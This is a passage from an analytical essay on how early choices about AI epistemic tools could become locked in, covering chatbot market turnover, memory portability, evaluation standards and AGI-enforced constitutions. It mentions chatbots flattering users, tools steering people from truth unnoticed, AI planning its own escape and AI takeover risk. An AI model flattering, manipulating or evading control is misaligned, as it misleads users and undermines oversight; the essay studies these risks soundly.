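User data gave Google only a small advantage in this study. The researchers estimate that access to all of Google's data would raise the share of Bing's results that people click on from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent, though they call this estimate speculative. *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults* (Hovenkamp, 2024) reaches a different conclusion using a theoretical model. In the model, search engines improve with use, so making one the default can affect competition significantly by giving it more searches to learn from. Whether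 user data gives a chatbot a large advantage could depend on how much its developers learn from conversations.

### Have chatbots locked anyone in?

The best AI model rarely stays the best for long. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median leader lasted about seven weeks. This is strong evidence that whoever is ahead at a given moment has no lasting technical advantage.

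This turnover is weaker evidence about users, who don't change chatbots every seven weeks. ChatGPT remained the most popular chatbot through most of it, but lost share. The analytics company Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT's share of visits to chatbot websites fell from about 87 per cent in January 2025 to about 65 per cent a year later, while the share of Google's Gemini rose from about 6 to about 21 per cent. So a large early lead didn't protect ChatGPT from a rival that Google could put in front of its existing customers. But these figures leave out use in apps and other software, and some people use several chatbots.

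Rapid turnover can also hide flaws that don't change. If users like a flaw, competition for those users can preserve it. Cheng and colleagues found flattery in models from several competing companies, so a user who switched from one to another might still have been flattered.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows that users' expectations can keep a company from changing its product, though not necessarily for long. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which was known for its flattery, with GPT-5. Many users protested, and within days OpenAI gave paying customers the old model back. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its own account only about one user in 1,000 still chose it on a given day.

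Memory could make it harder to switch AI tools. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past conversations, so someone who switches may have to explain her job, her illness and her children's names again. She can take some of this with her, because ChatGPT lets users export their conversations, and in October 2025 Anthropic began letting people import memories from other chatbots into Claude. European law also gives people a right to move personal data they have provided, though this may not cover what a company has inferred about them. Newcomers have a strong incentive to make importing easy, but the market leader has little incentive to help its users export their data.

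Defaults may matter more as chatbots become part of phones and browsers. In September 2025 an American court barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals for Gemini or its search engine, but let it keep paying other companies to favour its products.

### Tools that can defend themselves

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes the danger of "trust lock-in", in which people adopt tools they trust and trust tools that many others have adopted. A mediocre tool that arrives early could therefore keep its lead, especially if its developer has a commercial reason to let it praise itself. Unlike a keyboard layout, a chatbot can also tell users that its rivals are unreliable. Holding back a good tool wouldn't prevent trust lock-in, since some other tool would then get the early advantage.

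Reversibility matters most for tools that select what users see. Finnveden imagines people asking their AI assistants to protect them from being persuaded of views they now find repugnant. Such a filter could help against manipulation, but some of those views might be correct. The filter would also block the arguments for removing it, so users might never see a reason to turn it off, even though they could do so at any time. Communities might also pressure their members to use such a filter.

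Other people and practical mistakes would expose some of the filter's errors. But Finnveden expects bad states to be especially hard to correct in subjects like ethics, because someone with mistaken views may also have adopted the wrong standards for judging them.

### Agreeing on a method before knowing its answers

Finnveden also sees an opportunity that may not last. People may support a new way of finding the truth while they expect it to confirm their beliefs, but once they learn that it contradicts them, they have a reason to call it unreliable. For example, both sides in a dispute over immigration might agree to trust an AI's analysis before seeing its conclusions, but the losing side would be unlikely to agree afterwards.

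This resembles Bénabou's explanation of why groups protect messengers before there is any bad news. The United States Congress did something similar in 1974 when it created the Congressional Budget Office to estimate what bills would cost, before anyone knew whose bills its estimates would hurt. Both parties have since attacked the estimates, but neither has abolished the office.

Early support doesn't bind people unless it creates something like an office or a law. Someone who praised an AI system can later say that its developer has corrupted it. People may also guess what answers an AI system will give before they decide whether to support it. Forethought's 2024 essay assumes that most people expect good methods to support their views, but many already suspect chatbots of political bias. The chance to win early support may be mostly gone for subjects like immigration. It is more likely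 to remain for questions that people haven't yet taken sides on, such as whether an AI system can suffer.

### From the easiest to the hardest to reverse

David's early articles gave three conditions for path dependence that help rank the choices. The parts of a system have to fit together, people have to gain from using the same thing, and their investments have to be hard to reverse. Railway gauges meet all three, because a line with its own gauge can't exchange trains with its neighbours, and changing the gauge means relaying the track. Some AI tools meet the conditions much more fully than others. The times below are rough judgements.

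| Early choice | What holds it in place | How to reverse it | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Users' attachment to it | The developer replaces it | Days to months |
| Default assistant | Inattention, stored memories and contracts | Change the default and let people try a rival | Weeks to a few years |
| Training data | Copies all over the web | Select different text and train again | Months to years, but never for records nobody made |
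| Evaluation standards | Habit and comparison with older results | Agree on a better test and apply it to old and new models | Years, sometimes decades |
| Law | Organisations and officials that benefit from it | Pass a new law or win in court | Years, or until the ruler falls |
| Public trust | People's reluctance to retry what has failed them | Build a long record of reliability | A decade or more |

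A developer can usually withdraw a bad model quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI took only a few days to withdraw an update that had made ChatGPT flatter users excessively. But once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies.

Slanted training data is harder to deal with, because state propaganda, for instance, spreads to websites that don't look official. Developers can still filter it or add better text, and adding human text largely prevents model collapse. But they can't recover knowledge that nobody wrote down. If programmers stop publishing their solutions for ten years, no later decision can restore the missing discussions.

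Evaluation standards can survive decades of criticism. The statistician Ronald Fisher popularised the 5 per cent threshold for significance in 1925, and it is still the usual one, despite statisticians' long-standing complaints about its misuse. Journals, textbooks and software all rely on it. A test that ranked chatbots by how satisfied their users felt could become just as entrenched, and would reward flattery every time a company trained a new model. But AI researchers have an advantage over other scientists, because they can often run old models on a new test within days.

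Laws are hard to change, which can protect good practice as well as bad. Finnveden suggests it might be good to ban companies from paying to make someone else's AI more favourable to them. He is more cautious about banning AI from stating blatant falsehoods. Such a law could help if fair-minded judges applied it only to extreme cases, but it could also become a political weapon, and the power to repeal it would lie with the government that inherited it.

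Lost trust is hard to restore because no one can order people to trust. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield published a paper that wrongly linked the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella to autism. The vaccine was safe and the health service recommended it throughout, but the share of English children who had received it by the age of two fell from about 92 per cent in the mid-1990s to 80 per cent in 2003–04. It did not return to 92 per cent until 2012–13. An AI tool that had actually misled people would probably take longer to regain their trust, and people might distrust an honest rival too. Finnveden suggests that an institution with a long record could gain a semi-permanent advantage over later rivals, but the vaccine's history suggests that it could lose that advantage within a few years.

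## How much should this change the way AI is developed now?

Most bad early choices about AI tools would probably take between a few days and a few decades to reverse. How much this delay matters depends on what people decide in the meantime. If a chatbot misleads people about diets for ten years, the harm may end when the chatbot is fixed, but it could be permanent if officials relied on the chatbot during those years to make an irreversible decision, such as releasing a dangerous AI system.

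Suppose a society's judgement improves for a while, and that at some unknown time it has to make one irreversible decision. If the improvement is equally likely to end in any year, and the decision equally likely to arrive in any year, the chance that the decision arrives in time to benefit is

*L*/(*L* + *W*),

where *L* is how long the improvement lasts on average and *W* is the average wait for the decision.

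| Average life of the improvement | Decision expected in 5 years | Decision expected in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 29% | 9% |
| 10 years | 67% | 33% |
| 50 years | 91% | 71% |

An improvement can therefore be worth a lot without being permanent, if an important decision is close.

### Would far more capable AI wipe the slate clean?

People who care about the very long term often argue that the effects of most present actions will "wash out", with human extinction as the main exception. The philosopher William MacAskill sets out this objection in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) to answer it. Applied to public knowledge, the objection is roughly that if an AI far cleverer than any person can explain any subject to anybody in 2040, it will hardly matter whether people used honest or flattering chatbots in 2027.

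*Beware epistemic collapse* gives a further reason to doubt that present tools will keep working. Community Notes work because users who disagree about facts mostly agree about what counts as evidence. A superintelligent AI might overturn basic assumptions about causality, consciousness or even logic. If people then no longer agreed about what counts as evidence, fact-checking would be little help.

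The objection is strongest if AI has little effect until a breakthrough suddenly lets it improve itself very fast. Forethought calls this path a "silent intelligence explosion" and accepts that, in this case, most work on other changes could wait until superintelligent AI can help. It doubts that this is the most likely path, because technology rarely advances in such large jumps and existing AI seems close to changing how people make decisions.

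People have to decide how to build a superintelligent AI before they can ask it for advice, so they will have to rely on whatever beliefs and tools they have at the time. *AI for epistemics* lists other decisions that may be made early and have lasting effects, including whether to give AI systems rights and how to divide up resources in space. Even if an AI later explained perfectly what people got wrong, it might be unable to undo the mistakes.

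Finnveden thinks most of the risk of AI taking control from humans comes from "unforced errors". Hardly any powerful people want this to happen, but in his view many of them underestimate the danger. He wrote in 2024 that his probability of a takeover would more than halve if he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk.

Finnveden's estimate is one person's judgement, and it depends on his view that the danger is larger than most people think. It also describes the benefit of a complete cure, which no fact-checker or forecasting system will provide. Accurate beliefs may not be enough either, since two companies could both understand the danger and still race because each expects the other to. The estimate is a reason to take the decisions of the next few years seriously, but it doesn't show how much any particular tool would improve them.

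MacAskill also replies to people who think that preventing extinction or an AI takeover is the only way to affect the distant future. After a takeover, AI systems would probably build a civilisation of their own. People who try to prevent a takeover for the sake of the distant future therefore already believe that an event this century could make a civilisation lastingly better or worse. That makes it harder for them to insist that nothing else people do this century could have such an effect.

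### How AI could make institutions last

None of the historical states of public knowledge described earlier proved permanent, but AI could remove some of what ended them. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the fullest case for this in *AGI and Lock-in*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. They define a feature of society as locked in when far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before. The feature may keep changing, but only within a narrow range.

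MacAskill summarises how a dominant government could use AGI to preserve a constitution:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It makes all military and police AI obey the constitution, and has them look for anyone building AI that doesn't.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
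4. It regularly reloads the original to check that the working copies haven't drifted from their purpose.

A government with a stored copy of its founding AI could ask it about later developments, whereas judges today can only guess what the men who wrote the American constitution would have thought of the internet.

Stalin's successors could loosen his system because he had died, but a ruler who copied his mind into a computer could stay in power after his body died and staff the police with more copies. If AI systems made up most of the population and rulers could choose their preferences, later generations might not want change. People might also alter their own minds so that no evidence could shake their faith in a religion or political party.

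A government wouldn't need all these powers at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their rule for only 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each stage has a 90 per cent chance of success, the leaders have about a one in three chance of lasting 10,000 years. If every stage lasted only 10 years, their chance would be practically zero.

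Even so, leaders who face a 10 per cent risk of falling at every stage will eventually fall, because their chance of surviving all the stages shrinks towards zero as the stages add up. To have any chance of lasting for ever, they must also reduce the risk from one stage to the next. If the risk halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, they have about an 81 per cent chance of never falling.

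### Where the argument is weak

The first step is the hardest to believe, because it requires a ruler to give an AI exactly the goal he intends and to verify years later that it still has that goal. MacAskill relies on future advances in reading what goes on inside AI systems to make this possible. A ruler who trusted his AI before then might lose power to it.

Rules also need interpreting. A constitution that protects "persons" may not settle whether two copies of one mind are one person or two. Reloading the original AI would show how it answers the question, but if the question is new, the answer might depend on how it is asked.

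Outside competition ended several bad states in the past, so indefinite lock-in requires either one dominant power or a world in which defence is always much easier than attack. Past periods of easy defence were temporary, as when attackers overcame the advantage of castles. MacAskill replies that technology may one day stop producing surprises, but nobody can test this in advance.

Most of these mechanisms preserve power and values, not ways of forming beliefs. A permanent government might keep excellent scientists, and would want accurate reports of plots against it. Only altering people's minds would directly freeze how they respond to evidence. So the argument shows that badly informed people might set up something else that lasts forever, but not that their bad epistemic state would itself last forever.

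Supporters admit much of this uncertainty. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* lists lock-in as a weak point in its case for this century's importance, and calls its main discussion of the idea "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill isn't confident that the events he describes will happen. He estimates, also from personal judgement, that the expected variance in the value of the future (roughly, how widely the possible outcomes differ) will shrink by about a third this century.

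### Better judgement before more dangerous capabilities

Forethought suggests changing the order in which AI capabilities arrive by investing early in tools that help people understand their situation and coordinate. These tools would then be ready when more dangerous systems appear.

The proposal assumes that developers can advance understanding separately from other abilities. Finnveden gives some reasons to think they can. People building a technology can usually get quick feedback, use precise mathematics and divide the work into specialised parts. Forecasting a war or judging a policy requires them to combine messy evidence from many fields and correct for political bias. Different methods might therefore help with these two kinds of work.

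One such method is "past-casting", in which researchers would train an AI only on text from before a certain date, then test which kinds of reasoning best predict what happened next. This is difficult because websites update old articles, which leaks the answers. One team avoided the problem by using only a few sites with reliable dates, but this cut its system off from most of the web. For forecasts more than a year ahead, Finnveden would look for kinds of argument that work well over shorter periods and hope that they still work over longer ones.

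Even if the methods differ, an AI that is much better at strategy could also be better at planning its own escape or designing the next AI. Finnveden says he only suspects that it is good when understanding advances faster than building.

### Who gets the tools, and who tests them

Finnveden also wants AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get powerful forecasting and analysis tools at about the same time, so that each can check the others. A government with sole access to an AI that can predict how voters will react to a scandal could time its announcements and elections accordingly, and the opposition might never understand why it kept losing. Forethought warns that whoever has the best tools could use them to stay ahead. The proposal assumes that rivals will use the tools to catch each other's errors rather than to deceive the public more skilfully, and that whoever is ahead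 can be made to share.

Independent tests of AI truthfulness need less cooperation. Finnveden suggests that, besides counting false statements, testers check whether an AI contradicts itself when it talks to different audiences and whether it becomes evasive when a question involves its developer's interests. Testers could also measure whether people get worse at answering questions about a subject after discussing related subjects with the AI. If they do, the AI may be misleading them, even if each of its statements is true.

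A small organisation could run this last test. If 60 per cent of people normally answer a question correctly, a test with about 1,500 people in each of two groups would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 55 per cent. Forethought suggests that organisations with good incentives but little money should concentrate on evaluating tools instead of building them. The tests depend on somebody knowing the right answers, and on developers losing customers or contracts when their results are poor.

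Several competing sources would help where people don't trust any single tester. Finnveden imagines institutions with different politics each training a truth-seeking AI, then seeing where the systems agree. Agreement is strong evidence only if the systems' errors are independent. If five AIs each get yes-or-no questions wrong 20 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, all five will be wrong about once in 3,000 questions. But if half of each one's errors come from the same misleading training text, all five will be wrong at least one time in ten. Competing systems therefore need different information, like the local AIs discussed earlier, and having different owners isn't enough to provide it.

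### Using automated research

AI is doing a growing share of research and programming, and a company or government with enough computing power could use it to build epistemic tools. Forethought expects this to remove today's main obstacle, which is that too few people have seriously tried to build them. The remaining bottlenecks would be computing power, trust, and "ground truth", meaning a way to tell whether a tool's answers are right.

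| Kind of tool | Is there ground truth? | Main worry | Useful preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Yes, though it comes slowly for distant events | Too little data for testing methods | Train AIs on text with strict cut-off dates |
| Tracking misinformation | Often | People trust a bad tool and can't easily shift to a better one | Open tools that outsiders can audit |
| Philosophy and other conceptual research | Hardly any | The tool learns to satisfy people instead of informing them | Find training methods that reward truth |

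Forethought calls the last worry "epistemic misalignment", meaning that a powerful tool steers people away from the truth without anyone noticing. For instance, a society might rely on such a tool to decide which AI systems are conscious, and then either ignore the suffering of conscious ones or give power to ones that feel nothing.

Automation could also help the wrong people. Building a good misinformation tracker currently takes editorial judgement and knowledge of the subject, and responsible organisations tend to have more of both. If AI supplies these, the main requirement becomes computing power, which anyone with money can buy.

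Some preparation can't wait for better AI, because it depends on people. A ten-year record of human judgement takes ten years to collect, however many automated programmers are available. Forethought suggests collecting examples of wise decisions now and recording how researchers discuss their work.

Most of these ideas are still sketches. MacAskill says the actions on his own list in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) "aren't deeply vetted". The ideas also differ in how much they depend on the argument about lock-in. Independent tests and reliable archives would be worth funding even if every bad epistemic state ended within ten years. Delaying a useful AI system until society has better judgement has much greater downsides, so it needs a stronger reason to think that an early mistake would last or do irreversible harm. A permanent limit on the accuracy of AI advice, like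 the one discussed earlier, would need an even stronger reason.

### Who decides what a good state is?

Nobody is neutral about how people should form beliefs. A scientist may want society to give more weight to experiments, and a priest may want it to give more weight to scripture. AI developers also have opinions about this, and they have a commercial interest in selling their products.

Much of the work doesn't require settling such disputes. People with opposed politics can usually agree that a quotation should be genuine and that an AI shouldn't tell each side what it wants to hear. They have much more trouble agreeing on questions nobody can check, including many moral ones.

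The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, describes a proposal by Carl Shulman for questions whose answers can't be checked. Developers would train several very capable AIs to reason in different ways, for example by giving more weight to intuition or to simple theories. They would then test which AI did best in mathematics, science and forecasting, and ask that one the uncheckable questions. People who disagree about morality might accept its answers because they had already accepted the way it was chosen.

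The plan assumes, perhaps wrongly, that an AI that reasons well about checkable questions will also reason well about questions that can't be checked. An AI could predict elections well and still start from mistaken moral intuitions, and further reasoning would make those intuitions more consistent without correcting them. Bentham's Bulldog puts the probability at about 60 per cent that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions.

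Another plan is for philosophers to grade AIs on how well they reason, and then for the best of those AIs to grade the next generation, and so on. This works only if each generation can recognise better philosophy than it can produce. Forethought points out that small errors in the first AI judges could grow with each round.

### When good intentions go wrong

Attempts to lock in a good epistemic equilibrium could also lock in their designers' errors. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis found that far fewer women died after childbirth in his Vienna clinic once doctors washed their hands in a chlorine solution. Many leading doctors rejected his explanation. A system that scored claims by expert opinion would probably have warned the public against him, making his colleagues even less likely to reconsider. Designers can reduce this danger by publishing the evidence behind each score and letting rivals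 use the same data, but some danger will remain because they don't know which of their assumptions are wrong.

Commercial progress may also make careful early work irrelevant. AI researchers call it the "bitter lesson" that methods that make use of more computing power tend to beat those that build in human knowledge. A charity could spend two years teaching an AI the habits of expert forecasters, and the next commercial model could forecast better without that training. Finnveden therefore favours work that benefits from more computing power and that companies have little reason to do, such as having AI write and later settle millions of forecasting questions. He also favours experiments on which arguments lead people towards the truth. Experiments with human forecasters have to start before the events happen, because people already know how recent events turned out, whereas researchers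 can test an old AI at any time on events that happened after its training.

There is no complete answer to the worry that better understanding will help bad actors. An accurate forecasting tool is as useful to a general planning an invasion as to an aid agency planning for a famine. Research on manipulation has the same problem. One proposal is to train AIs to manipulate volunteers so that people can learn to recognise the tricks, but anyone who stole the results could use the most effective ones. Giving several rivals access limits the advantage any one of them gains, but it also gives more people the means to do harm. Tools that trace claims to their sources are safer because they are more useful for detecting lies than for spreading them.

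### A good destination or an open road

If nobody knows exactly what a good epistemic state looks like, it may be wiser to avoid getting stuck than to aim for a particular state. Forethought proposes a similar goal for society as a whole called "viatopia", an intermediate state on track for a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. In the same way, a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants can still get an education that leaves many careers open. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) lists explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep options open.

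Measures that help people form accurate beliefs now usually also make it easier to change course later. Examples include public archives, independent tests and chatbots that let users take their data elsewhere.

When a good state needs everyone to adopt the same thing, establishing it conflicts with keeping it safe from capture and easy to replace. Liars lose most if the whole public accepts one trusted record of who has lied, but a single record is also the easiest for a government to capture and the hardest to replace. Three competing records would be safer from capture, but each liar could tell his supporters to believe the one that favours him.

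The harder a commitment is to reverse, the more confident people should be before making it. Suppose a country considers making one AI fact-checker its official standard for a hundred years. A good one is worth 10 a year, a bad one is worth minus 10, and keeping several in competition is worth 5. If the choice is irreversible, the country should be more than 75 per cent sure that the fact-checker is good. If it would notice a bad choice and return to competition after ten years, it needs to be only about 23 per cent sure. These numbers are invented, and the lower threshold applies only if people misled by a bad fact-checker would still notice that it was bad, which is least likely on questions nobody can easily check.

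Waiting can also remove ways out of a bad equilibrium, as it did for the declining society in the first worked example, and holding back a good tool lets another tool take the early lead. A developer who worries about lock-in could instead release the tool, make its tests and data public, and set a date by which users must decide again whether to use it.
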